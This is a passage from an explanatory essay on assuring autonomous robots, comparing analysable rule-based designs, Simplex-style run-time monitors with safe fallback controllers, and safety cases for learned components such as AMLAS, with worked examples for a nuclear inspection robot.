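Plant operators may also find proofs unpersuasive. At the 2019 workshop, Luckcuck found that most nuclear operators assumed by default that software would fail, and made no safety claims about it. An operator who makes that assumption gains little from a verified program, however good the proof.

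### Systems built this way

Farrell and colleagues describe 11 autonomous systems that researchers discussed at a workshop in June 2024. They class machine learning as "not central" in eight of them.

One of the eight is DAISY, a robot-assisted system for deciding how urgently patients in an emergency department need care, and what care they need. Clinicians wrote its rules, which the system applies to a patient's vital signs, demographic details, reported symptoms and the parts of the body affected. It then suggests possible diagnoses, investigations, simple treatments and referrals, and a clinician makes the final decision. The developers chose rules so that hospital staff could examine the reasoning and compare it with their own. DAISY is a proof of concept that nobody has yet evaluated with real patients, so it shows that such a system can be built with readable rules but not how accurate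 it is.

Another example is Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Groups of rules control its movements, speech and lights, and residents can add behaviours of their own. Researchers used model checking to verify how the robot makes decisions, and provided a way to verify the behaviours that residents add. When behaviours are written as readable rules, a developer may only need to run the tool again to check a new one, whereas a developer who retrained a neural network to add a behaviour might have to repeat thousands of tests.

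Even a readable design can behave differently on real hardware. One team wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm for catching space debris, such as choosing a valid place to grip and avoiding collisions. They checked them using proofs, monitors, simulation and a physical test rig. Some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical equipment.

Two of the remaining three systems use learning or computer vision to perceive their surroundings. An underwater vehicle uses neural networks to label sonar images, and a firefighting drone finds the fire with an ordinary camera and a thermal one. The third is a nuclear inspection robot, and requirements in that sector restrict the use of machine learning. These examples fit the expectation that perception is usually the task left for opaque techniques after designers have used analysable ones wherever they can.

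The 11 systems are not a representative sample, though, because the participants came from research communities that specialise in formal methods and rule-based agents, and several of the systems are prototypes or competition entries. According to Farrell and colleagues, the clearest successes so far are in controlled surroundings such as closed factories and warehouses.

### Do analysable methods perform worse?

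Many engineers use neural networks because they expect them to be more accurate. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) challenged this expectation. It argued that on data with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, learned models that people can read, such as short rule lists, often perform about as well as complex ones. Many different models usually fit such data almost equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. Explanations added to an opaque model afterwards are a poor substitute, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it and could replace it.

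Her best-known example was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from a county in Florida.

Later work on tables of data partly supports Rudin. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

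score = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

An engineer can draw every curve and find an upper limit on the score by adding their highest points. Such a model is learned from data but is still analysable.

However, opaque methods for tables have also improved. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) tested TabPFN, a large neural network trained on artificial tables. On 29 classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN scored 0.939 on a scale where the worst method on each dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and is also hard to read, scored 0.752 without tuning. The scale magnifies small differences, so these scores do not show how many extra errors a designer would accept by choosing an additive model.

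Most image and language models that researchers call interpretable are not analysable. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen and colleagues (2019) built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with patches from its training pictures. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the corresponding ordinary networks. A person can see which patches mattered, but a deep network still computes the similarity, and nobody can establish how it will score every image. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a text classifier that bases its answer on scores for named concepts. It performs about as well as ordinary classifiers, but a language model still produces the scores.

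Rudin's argument therefore helps a designer who wants to predict equipment failures from a table of sensor readings or rank patients by their vital signs, but it is much less helpful for finding people in camera images. Farrell and colleagues describe the general choice as a trade-off between rule-based approaches, which are often easier to verify, and learned ones, which typically cope better with large problems.

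The more accurate design may also be the one whose safety is harder to demonstrate. Suppose the robot's obstacle-detection network actually misses one obstacle in 20,000, but the team can stage only 3,000 tests, enough to support a claim of one in 1,000. A laser scanner with hand-written rules misses one in 5,000, but it is simple enough for the team to supplement the tests with measurements and proofs, which together support a claim of one in 2,000. The scanner has the better safety case, even though it misses four times as many obstacles as the network.

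Supporters of the first view could reply that nobody knows the network's true failure rate, so a regulator cannot treat it as safer. This seems right for a single decision, but it is less convincing as a permanent policy, because operators who never use a network do not collect the experience that might show it to be safer.

### Cheaper proofs

Analysable code has also had a practical disadvantage, because proofs about it required a great deal of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates C programs correctly. The proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

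AI models can now do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library many semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude had to prove that the test program would finish normally on every possible input up to a certain size.

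According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs took a few weeks, with inputs limited to 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years. It could not prove some of the programs crash-free.

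An engineer does not have to trust an AI model that writes a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. Under the first view, a designer can therefore use an opaque AI system to produce an analysable component. The AI system is needed only during development, and the robot carries just the code and rules that have passed the check.

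Other projects support the same conclusion. *log who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents built and proved their own version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete program in the machine code of ordinary PC processors, so the proof does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

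None of this work concerns a robot's decisions. Anthropic's proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, whereas a robot typically runs many programs at once and has to act by a deadline. Proving that a program does not crash is also much weaker than proving that a robot never drives towards an obstacle. But if proofs keep getting cheaper, analysable components will become cheaper to justify. This will help less with a network that recognises people, as long as nobody can specify its task.

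### What the proofs leave uncovered

A proof shows that code meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write programs with proofs, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. The property that the inspection robot's engineers proved has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover turning. A long robot that turns on the spot can hit someone with its rear corner, and the model checker would not report an error.

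Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. The cryptography company Succinct reported something similar in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. The main human bottleneck was the definitions that the proofs relied on, which people had to check line by line. They spent most of their time making Claude's versions readable.

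Bugs can also sit in code that the proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of a program with proofs in Lean, a language for writing and checking them. In 105 million runs, the program's own code had no memory errors, but the test found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. In Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, the developers of two verified cryptographic libraries report the same pattern over a decade: large verified components stayed free of bugs, while faults kept appearing in the unverified code that connected them to other software.

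The inspection robot has connecting code of this kind between its laser scanner and its decision program. If the scanner reports an obstacle at 1,500 millimetres and the connecting code reads this as centimetres, the decision program will treat the nearest obstacle as 15 metres away and drive forward, as its rules allow. Engineers would probably discover the error the first time they put a box in front of the robot, so even a fully verified decision program needs some ordinary testing on the real machine.

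## Second view: keep the opaque component and check it with a simpler one

Analysable components still cannot do some tasks, such as recognising people in camera images. Under the second view, designers keep the opaque component for these tasks and add a simpler one that checks the opaque component's output or effects and takes over before something goes wrong. The safety case then depends mainly on the simpler component. The pond robot's whiskers and the buffer zone in front of the inspection robot's barrier both work this way.

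### Why guard a component instead of assuring it

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who specialise in safety-critical systems, argue for this view in detail in their report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025). They describe three ways to make a system dependable. Engineers can avoid faults by building components so carefully that they contain few or none. They can also tolerate faults by catching errors before they do harm, or manage failures, for example by making a faulty train stop.

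Makers of conventional safety-critical software rely mostly on avoiding faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is infeasible for neural networks, because avoiding faults requires a near-complete understanding of how a component works, but developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a program that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has, on test results alone, only about an even chance of lasting another 10,000. But if reviewers have also studied its design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, it is likely to last another 100,000 hours after the same test. That may be enough for a small fleet's first year, and the experience of that year can support a claim about the next. In this way, aircraft software can meet targets far stricter than testing alone could demonstrate. Nobody can study a large neural network's design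 closely enough to gain the same confidence, so claims about its reliability have to rest on tests alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to tolerate the network's faults. They call this the *dependability perspective*, and contrast it with a *trustworthiness perspective*, which tries to assure the learned component itself through careful training and examination. Where a safety case falls between the two depends on how much "credit" it takes for the learned component, meaning how far its claims rely on that component working.

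A safety case that takes no credit for the inspection robot's obstacle detector assumes that the detector may report anything at any time, so a laser scanner has to prevent every collision. A case that takes full credit relies on the detector alone to meet the target of one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands. A case in between might claim only that the detector misses at most one person in 100, which would require about 300 failure-free tests. The scanner would still have to meet the full target, but the operator could expect it to intervene less often.

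The idea of checking an opaque component with a simpler one is older than neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby compare it to the methods engineers developed for using off-the-shelf software of uncertain quality in critical systems.

The strength of the claim a guard can support depends on the information the guard needs. A drone that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace needs only a conventional navigation system to check its position and a conventional guidance system to turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the job to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track instead of a lane in traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements of learned components and guards, and regard only the four with a conventionally engineered backup as assured. A guard that needs learned perception, as many guards on public roads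 would, cannot support the same claims.

A guard also needs a definition of what it should prevent. A rule such as "never touch the barrier" is easy to check while the robot is moving, but "grade corrosion correctly" is hard to check because a simple program that could tell whether a grade was right could do the grading itself. A guard therefore helps much more with the robot's movements than with its inspection reports.

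Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) put the case more bluntly in a two-page position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They want engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI", and governments to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk applications. They also call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem. The paper is too short to establish that, but the case for guards doesn't depend on it. A guard is useful whenever engineers cannot demonstrate that a component is reliable enough, even if the component is in fact reliable enough.

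### The Simplex architecture

Many systems of this kind use the *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running. If the new controller behaved incorrectly, the old one could take over.

A Simplex system has a *high-performance controller*, which does the job well but isn't guaranteed to be safe, and a *safe controller*, which is simple enough to verify but may do the job badly. A monitor selects which one controls the machine. In the inspection robot, the high-performance controller could be a neural network that steers and sets the speed, and the safe controller could be a few lines of code that apply the brakes.

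Many times a second, the monitor reads the robot's position and speed and works out whether the safe controller could still prevent an accident if the network stayed in control a little longer. If so, the network's commands go to the motors. If not, the monitor switches the motors to the safe controller's commands. It can return control to the network once the danger has passed.

The switch must happen while the safe controller can still recover. If the monitor waits until the robot is about to touch the barrier, no brake can prevent the collision. So the engineers have to work out which combinations of position and speed the safe controller can recover from, and make the monitor switch before the robot leaves that set.

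In *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) proved a switching rule of this kind for a car that must pull over and stop at a given point. The car can stop in time if its remaining distance is at least v²/2b, where v is its speed and b its comfortable braking rate. They treated the high-performance controller as a black box that might accelerate as hard as the car physically can.

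Their monitor leaves the black box in control only if the car could still stop after two more control cycles of full acceleration. A decision to switch takes effect only in the next cycle, so if the monitor doesn't switch now, the black box will keep control for two cycles before the safe controller can act. Kobayashi and his colleagues found this rule by attempting the proof and seeing what it required. The proof needs no evidence about how the black box works, but it assumes correct sensor readings, so they suggest adding a safety margin to allow for errors.

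### A robot approaching a barrier

The same reasoning changes the earlier calculation for the inspection robot. That calculation assumed that the robot would keep a steady speed during its reaction time, but a faulty network might speed up instead. Let c be the greatest acceleration the motors can produce. After a reaction time t, the robot's speed has risen from v to v + ct, and the distance it needs is

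d = vt + ½ct² + (v + ct)²/2a,

where a is the braking deceleration, as before.

Suppose the monitor runs every 0.15 seconds, so that two cycles take 0.3 seconds, and that both c and a are 1 metre per second squared. If the robot starts at 1 metre per second, it travels 0.345 metres before the brakes act. By then it is moving at 1.3 metres per second and needs another 0.845 metres to stop. The total is 1.19 metres, compared with 0.8 metres if its speed stays steady until the brakes act. A buffer zone of 1.2 metres would leave a margin of only 1 centimetre instead of 40. If the robot's estimate of its position can be wrong by up to 40 centimetres, the monitor must switch 1.59 metres from the barrier.

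Switching too late would be dangerous even if the network behaved well. If the monitor switched only when the robot was 0.7 metres from the barrier, and the robot was travelling at a steady 1 metre per second, it would have 0.4 metres left when the brakes acted and would hit the barrier at about 0.45 metres per second.

The designers could get some of the distance back by fitting an electronic limiter that stops the motors from driving the robot faster than 1 metre per second. A robot already at that speed could not accelerate, so it would again need only 0.8 metres, plus the allowance for position error. The designers would then have to justify the limiter in the safety case as well.

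They could also let the threshold depend on speed. At 0.5 metres per second the formula gives about 0.52 metres, so a slow robot could photograph a drum much closer to the barrier than a fixed zone would allow. This would complicate the monitor's program slightly and make its speed measurement part of the safety function.

Returning control to the network can also cause problems. If the network keeps directing the robot towards the barrier, the robot may repeatedly brake, regain its margin and accelerate again. Engineers call this *chattering*. They can prevent it by keeping the safe controller active for a minimum time, though this makes each intervention longer.

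Braking is a suitable fallback for this robot because the robot is usually safe when standing still. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its safe controller has to keep it flying, which gives the engineers much more to verify.

### Three designs and where the work falls

Simplex is one of several ways to tolerate a network's errors. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022), a guide from a professional network of safety engineers, compares three under objective ARC1-5, which says that a system should tolerate incorrect outputs from its learned components. The guide justifies the objective by estimating that even the best learned components are likely to have an error density orders of magnitude higher than that of conventional safety-critical software.

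The simplest design puts a *validity checker*, written as ordinary software, after the network. If the checker rejects an answer, the network runs again, on a slightly altered input if necessary. For example, if the obstacle detector reports a drum 2 metres away and then 9 metres away a tenth of a second later, the checker can reject the second answer because nothing in the store moves that fast. But it would accept a steady report of a clear path while a worker was crouching in the aisle. Most of the assurance work goes into the checker, especially into showing which errors it catches, but the safety case must also address the plausible wrong answers it accepts. The designers must also decide what happens if the second attempt fails, and allow for the distance the robot covers in the meantime. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that it may be hard to design a checker that protects the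 system without restricting the network too much.

Alternatively, several different networks can do the same task in parallel and vote on the answer, much as aircraft carry several flight computers. If two detectors report a person and one reports a clear path, the robot stops. The voting program is easy to verify, but voting helps only if the networks rarely make the same mistake, so developers mainly have to show that the networks differ enough. Networks that share much of their training data may all miss the crouching worker. This design also has more opaque components than the others, and developers have to train and maintain each one.

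The Simplex arrangement puts a learned channel beside a conventional one that is always safe but may perform very poorly, with a safety switch between them. According to the guide, much of the assurance may come from the conventional software and the switch, so the learned channel needs less. Of the three designs, this one comes closest to the saving that Luckcuck and colleagues describe, although it limits the network's authority rather than the number of networks. Developers must still show that the conventional channel is safe in every situation in which it might take over, and that the switch acts in time.

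### How aviation shares out the assurance

Civil aviation has formal rules for this kind of reduction. Engineers give each function a *development assurance level* from E to A. Level A requires the most rigorous development and is for functions whose failure would be worst. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that when a simple monitor guards a complex function, engineers may develop the monitor to level A and the complex function only to level C.

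They then ask whether a neural network could benefit from the same rule. Under current practice, a network inside a level A system would have to meet three conditions:

- The network itself must reach at least level C, and the designers may take credit for a safeguard only once. If they have already lowered the requirement on a drone's flight controls because the drone carries a parachute, they cannot lower it again because of a monitor.
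- The monitor must correctly detect every failure of the network, in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and her colleagues think designers could meet the last condition by isolating the monitor, but are unsure whether the first two can be met. There is no agreed method for showing that a neural network has reached a given level, even level C, so the monitor reduces the work on the network but doesn't remove it. Detecting every failure seems impossible if the monitor must recognise every wrong output. It seems more feasible if the monitor tracks the aircraft's position and speed, because it then has to catch only the errors that bring the aircraft near danger.

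The boundary between network and monitor also matters. Developers usually clean up sensor data before passing it to a network. If the monitor uses the same cleaned-up data, the cleaning software has to meet level A as well, because an error there could make both give wrong outputs.

Pairing a neural network with conventional software does not always reduce the level of assurance the network needs. In one collision-avoidance system for drones, neural networks handle most situations, and a conventional lookup table handles the situations where the networks do badly. Each covers situations that the other doesn't, so losing either leaves a gap. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the networks need the full level of assurance, so the design saves memory and power but doesn't reduce the work on the safety case.

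The international standards organisation ASTM publishes a standard for designs that do have a monitor and a fallback. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call F3269, applies the Simplex idea to unmanned aircraft under the name *run-time assurance*. ASTM first approved it in 2017 and still lists the 2021 edition as active. The standard describes one way to design such a system, and a developer who follows it must still satisfy the aviation authority.

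The standard distinguishes two limits. The *predefined bounds* are the limits of safe operation, and if the aircraft crosses them, the scheme has failed. The *trigger threshold* lies inside them and is where the monitor hands control to a recovery function. For the inspection robot, the barrier would be the bound and 1.19 metres the threshold. Designers must measure and allow for every delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

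They must also calculate where the protection applies, since it covers only the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. For example, the robot's monitor might work throughout the store, while its brakes stop it in time only on dry floors. The scheme would then give no assurance on wet floors, and the operator would have to keep the robot off them.

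One of ASTM's examples is the ground collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. The component that nobody can fully assure is the pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness. The system intervenes only when a crash into the ground is imminent. It flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Fenn and colleagues write that there is compelling evidence for run-time assurance in aviation, and cite a test of a version of this system. The example shows that a monitor can work without any analysis of the component it guards, but this hazard is relatively easy to monitor because the ground does not move.

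### Safe-ROS: a monitored robot in a mock nuclear store

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025), a project at the University of Manchester, applied the second view to a robot much like the one in the running example. It added a safety system to a small four-wheeled robot that drives between inspection points in a nuclear waste store. The name comes from the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software for connecting a robot's components. The robot's ordinary navigation software estimates its position from laser scans, plans a path and sends speed commands to the wheels.

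The safety system is a belief-desire-intention program with a single plan. If the laser scanner detects anything within 5 centimetres, the program adds the belief "too close" and sends a stop signal. A small piece of software called the orchestrator normally passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels unchanged, but replaces them with zero when it receives the stop signal.

The team verified the two parts separately. They used a model checker to show that whenever the program believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. They modelled the orchestrator's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and proved that only zero-speed commands get through after a stop request and that commands otherwise pass unchanged.

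These proofs leave several gaps. "Eventually" sets no time limit, because the model checker could not handle explicit times. The first proof is about the program's beliefs. The program adds the belief "stopped" when it sends the signal, so the proof does not show that the wheels stop. The Dafny proof is about a model of the orchestrator, not the Python program that runs on the robot.

A robot with the inspection robot's reaction time of 0.3 seconds and deceleration of 1 metre per second squared could stop within 5 centimetres only if it was moving at less than about 0.14 metres per second. The Manchester robot may react and brake faster, but the safety case would need measurements to show this.

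Benjumea and her colleagues tested the system in a simulated waste store and then in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In the simulation, the safety system stopped the robot frequently. The team adjusted the navigation software to keep its paths away from unsafe areas, but the safety system still intervened several times. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. They do not say how many times they did this, so readers cannot estimate a failure rate from the result.

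A stopped robot is not necessarily safe, for instance if it stops near something hazardous. A full safety case would need to define which states are safe and how the robot recovers from a stop. In this prototype, the safety system shared its laser scanner and computer with the navigation software, so a single broken scanner could leave both without laser data. The team wants to separate the two systems in a final version.

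The navigation software in these tests used probabilistic methods, not a large neural network. The stop rule would work the same way with a network, because it does not depend on how the robot chose its path. However, the robot might get too close more or less often.

### What interventions cost

How much interventions disrupt the task depends on how often they happen and how long they last. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) reports mixed results for a wheeled path-following robot. The Simplex design kept the robot within 0.9 metres of the path, as planned. On one path, the monitor never needed to switch to the safe controller, and the average speed of 0.543 metres per second almost matched that of the high-performance controller alone. On a square path, the monitor did switch, and the safe controller then had to stay in charge for 12.45 seconds to prevent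 unsafe switching back and forth. At the average speed on the other path, the robot would cover almost 7 metres in that time.

Newer work shortens the interruptions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a system with several safe controllers, each able to recover from different situations. The high-performance controller needed only one intervention per run on average, the longest lasted 1.05 seconds, and the deviation from the path stayed below 1 metre.

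Suppose the inspection robot travels at 1 metre per second, needs one intervention every 50 metres, and stands still during each one. Stops of 12.45 seconds would then reduce its average speed by about 20%, and stops of 1.05 seconds by about 2%.

These gains come partly from a better estimate of when the safe controller can still recover. Engineers can calculate a single set of recoverable states in advance, which makes the monitor fast, but the set has to be cautious, so the monitor switches earlier than necessary. The monitor can instead recalculate the set as the robot moves, which is less cautious but takes computing power that a small robot may not have. The 2026 design does most of the calculation in advance and adapts the result to the current situation. It needed added safety margins on a physical robot because the real machine behaved in ways that the model left out. Wider margins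 generally mean earlier switching, so simulation results probably understate how early the monitor switches on a real robot.

Both experiments concern path-following, where the hazard is measured as a distance that software can easily calculate. They provide little evidence about a robot surrounded by people, where the monitor has to allow for what each person might do next.

Another way to reduce unnecessary fallbacks is to make the high-performance controller avoid situations that trigger the monitor. The Manchester team did this by adjusting their navigation software by hand. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one for the same purpose. The drawback is that the network may have to reject a safe manoeuvre because it would trigger the monitor.

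Designers can also add a layer between the two. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of nuclear power stations, where an ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it if it drifts towards unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system stops it as a last resort. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive. In the inspection robot, a second neural network could slow the robot down whenever it detected something it didn't recognise, so that the laser scanner seldom had to stop it. The safety case could take little or no credit for this network, and an error in it would mostly cause delays.

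### Is the monitor just one more component to assure?

One objection is that adding a monitor means the safety case must cover a monitor, a switch and a fallback as well as the network. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking adds complexity and can introduce new failures and hazards. Conventional safeguards can do the same. For example, a fire suppression system adds the hazard that it might fail.

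Whether the monitor saves work depends on how the engineers can assure it. Suppose the safety case requires the laser scanner and its rules to meet the whole target of one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands. If the engineers could assure them only by testing, they would need about 30,000 failure-free demands, as many as for the network. Another 300 tests to show that the network is reasonably good would bring the total to about 30,300. The monitor would then save no work, and the objection would be right.

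The scanner reduces testing in two ways. Engineers can check its rules exhaustively and measure its range, so they need fewer tests to reach the same confidence. It also does not change when the network does. If the developers retrain the network four times, testing all five versions against the full target takes 150,000 demands. With the scanner, even a team that relied entirely on testing would need about 30,000 for the scanner and 300 for each version of the network, or 31,500 in all. This calculation ignores any further reduction from combining the reliability of the network and the scanner, which depends on whether they fail independently. ASTM presents the saving on upgrades as one of the main benefits of run-time assurance, but offers no measurements of it. It revised its standard in 2021 so that developers could upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to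 the approval.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says a run-time layer is meant to restrict the learned controller's authority, not to make that controller verifiable. A monitored system has more components than an unmonitored one, which looks worse on a simple count, but the added components are analysable and the opaque one can do less harm.

The monitor can also fail. A broken scanner that always reports "nothing there" gives the same output as a working scanner in an empty aisle. ASTM requires designers to detect and handle such failures. They could, for example, fix a small marker to the robot's frame, where the scanner should always detect it, and have the robot stop if the marker disappears from the readings.

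The objection becomes stronger as the monitor grows. Fenn and colleagues warn that a design with several monitors and fallbacks may need complex logic to choose between them under uncertainty, and that this logic could be at least as hard to assure as the network. A simple monitor can also become complex when engineers try to avoid needless stops. If the inspection robot keeps stopping for cables that hang from the shelves, its engineers may add a rule to ignore narrow objects. They then have to show that the scanner will never mistake a person's leg for a cable, which is much harder than showing that it stops for everything.

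## Third view: make the case for the learned component itself

Some tasks have neither an analysable substitute nor a simple guard. For example, a driverless car has to obey stop signs. A laser scanner can detect a plate on a post but usually cannot tell what the sign means, so it cannot check whether a neural network has overlooked one. A map of known signs would reveal many of the network's misses, but not a missed temporary sign that is too new to be on the map. Under the third view, engineers gather evidence that the network itself is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby, who prefer guards, call this the trustworthiness perspective.

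Such evidence can also reduce the protection a component needs. In the earlier example, tests of the inspection robot's obstacle detector fell short of the target by a factor of ten, and other mitigations had to make up the difference. If better evidence showed that the detector met the target on its own, the robot could do without the laser scanner, which causes needless stops. This is most realistic where the target is modest, as it is for the network that looks for faulty welds.

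### AMLAS: a safety case for a stop-sign detector

Researchers at the University of York developed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a network that finds stop signs in video from a car's camera. The car is hypothetical, and the numbers only illustrate the method.

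The first stage sets out what the detector must achieve in this car. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then use the number of signs on the road, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to work out what the detector has to do in each frame. It must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. It must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The safety case now links a hazard (a car entering a junction without stopping) to numbers that developers can test.

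The detector has to meet the 95% requirement for each sign, not just on average. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 80 metres in 4 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second takes 120 frames in that time. If a detector misses each sign in 6 of the 120 frames, the car still has plenty of chances to react. If another detector misses one sign in 20 completely and finds the others in every frame, its average is also 95%, but the car drives through 5% of stop signs.

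In the second stage, developers translate these requirements into a measure they can use in training. The example uses *mean average precision*, a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed signs, false alarms and how closely the detector's boxes fit the signs. The detector must score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. The evidence from this stage is an argument, backed by expert review or simulation, that a detector with this score also meets the three original requirements. The argument needs care, because a detector can miss more signs and still reach the same score if it raises fewer false alarms.

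The third stage is about data. Paterson and colleagues want the images to be relevant to the car's surroundings, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign, and complete, covering all the listed conditions. Six conditions with three or four levels each give 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, and developers need images of every combination that could occur. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. It also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds artificial ones. The safety case then includes a record of these problems and their solutions, although a reviewer might still ask how closely the artificial rain resembles real rain.

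Training comes fourth. The team starts from a network that already works in a driverless truck, trains many candidates and chooses the one with the best balance between misses and false alarms. A log records the reason for each choice, so reviewers can question the decisions that produced the weights even though they can't trace a requirement to particular ones.

In the fifth stage, the team verifies the chosen network independently of its development, using images that the developers have not seen. These include difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A tool called DeepCert adds more and more fog to the images until the network fails its requirement. In the example, this happens at 0.5 on the tool's scale, so the engineers have to show that the car will not normally meet thicker fog.

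The last stage covers the network's use in the real car. The car's computer needs a lighter version of the software that stores the weights less precisely. This can make the network less accurate, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer. They also have to monitor the detector on the road and arrange for the car to switch to another component or way of driving if the detector stops meeting its requirements. This kind of safety case therefore keeps some of the protection that the second view relies on. Monitoring can also reveal hazards that nobody thought of. For example, when doctors began using an AI system to diagnose prostate cancer, it turned out that the system could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue.

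Other teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, and a wildfire alarm. These applications show that the method is usable, but not that it makes systems safer or how much other protection it makes unnecessary. Paterson and colleagues still see no settled way to define precise safety measures for learned components or to justify the requirements on data.

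### From test results to a failure rate

An AMLAS case does not by itself give a failure rate. The verification images contain more fog and darkness than the car will usually encounter, so a network that fails on 2% of them may fail much less often on the road. To estimate the failure rate on the road, engineers need an *operational profile*, which describes how likely each kind of input is in actual use.

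Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine this profile with robustness tests, which measure how often small changes to an input lead to a wrong answer. They divide the possible inputs into cells, each small enough that the right answer is the same throughout. If wᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and fᵢ is the proportion of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong, the probability of a wrong answer on a random input is

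p = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

Because the right answer is the same throughout a cell, nobody has to label each test. If one photograph in the cell shows a worker, so do all its slightly altered versions. A computer that tests 100 altered images per second finishes 300,000 in 50 minutes, about the time it takes to stage ten encounters in the waste store.

For the inspection robot's obstacle detector, a much simplified calculation with three large cells might look like this.

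| Position of the worker | Share of inputs | Proportion missed | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in clear view | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| Crouching | 9% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.000045 |
| Partly hidden by a drum | 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.000100 |

The total is 0.000154, or about one miss in 6,500. Nearly two thirds of it comes from a position that makes up 1% of inputs. If a new maintenance routine raised that share to 2%, with correspondingly fewer workers standing in clear view, the same network would miss about one worker in 3,900. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on the accuracy of the operational profile, and operators have the least data on the rarest situations, which may matter most.

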